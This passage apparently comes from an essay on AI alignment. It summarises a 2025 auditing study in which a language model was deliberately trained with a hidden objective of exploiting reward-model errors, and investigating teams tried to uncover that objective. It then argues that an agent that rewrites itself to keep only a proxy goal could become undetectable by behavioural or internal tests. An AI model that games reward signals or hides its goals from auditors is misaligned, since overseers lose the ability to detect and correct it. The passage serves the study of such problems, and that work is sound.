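In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what it had been trained to do. Three teams found the hidden objective, using methods that included examining the model's internal signals and searching its training data. The model also exploited errors that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. A single aim predicts this new behaviour, which counts against the idea that the model had learned only a list of separate habits. The researchers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective themselves, but nobody can check an answer that way when a goal has arisen by accident.

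If an agent can rewrite itself, the result of the test may depend on when it is run. Once the agent has deleted its ideal goal and kept only the proxy, its program may be identical to the program of an agent that never had any other goal. No test of behaviour or internal signals could then distinguish the two. Records might show that they had different histories, but by Railton's condition they would now have the same goal.
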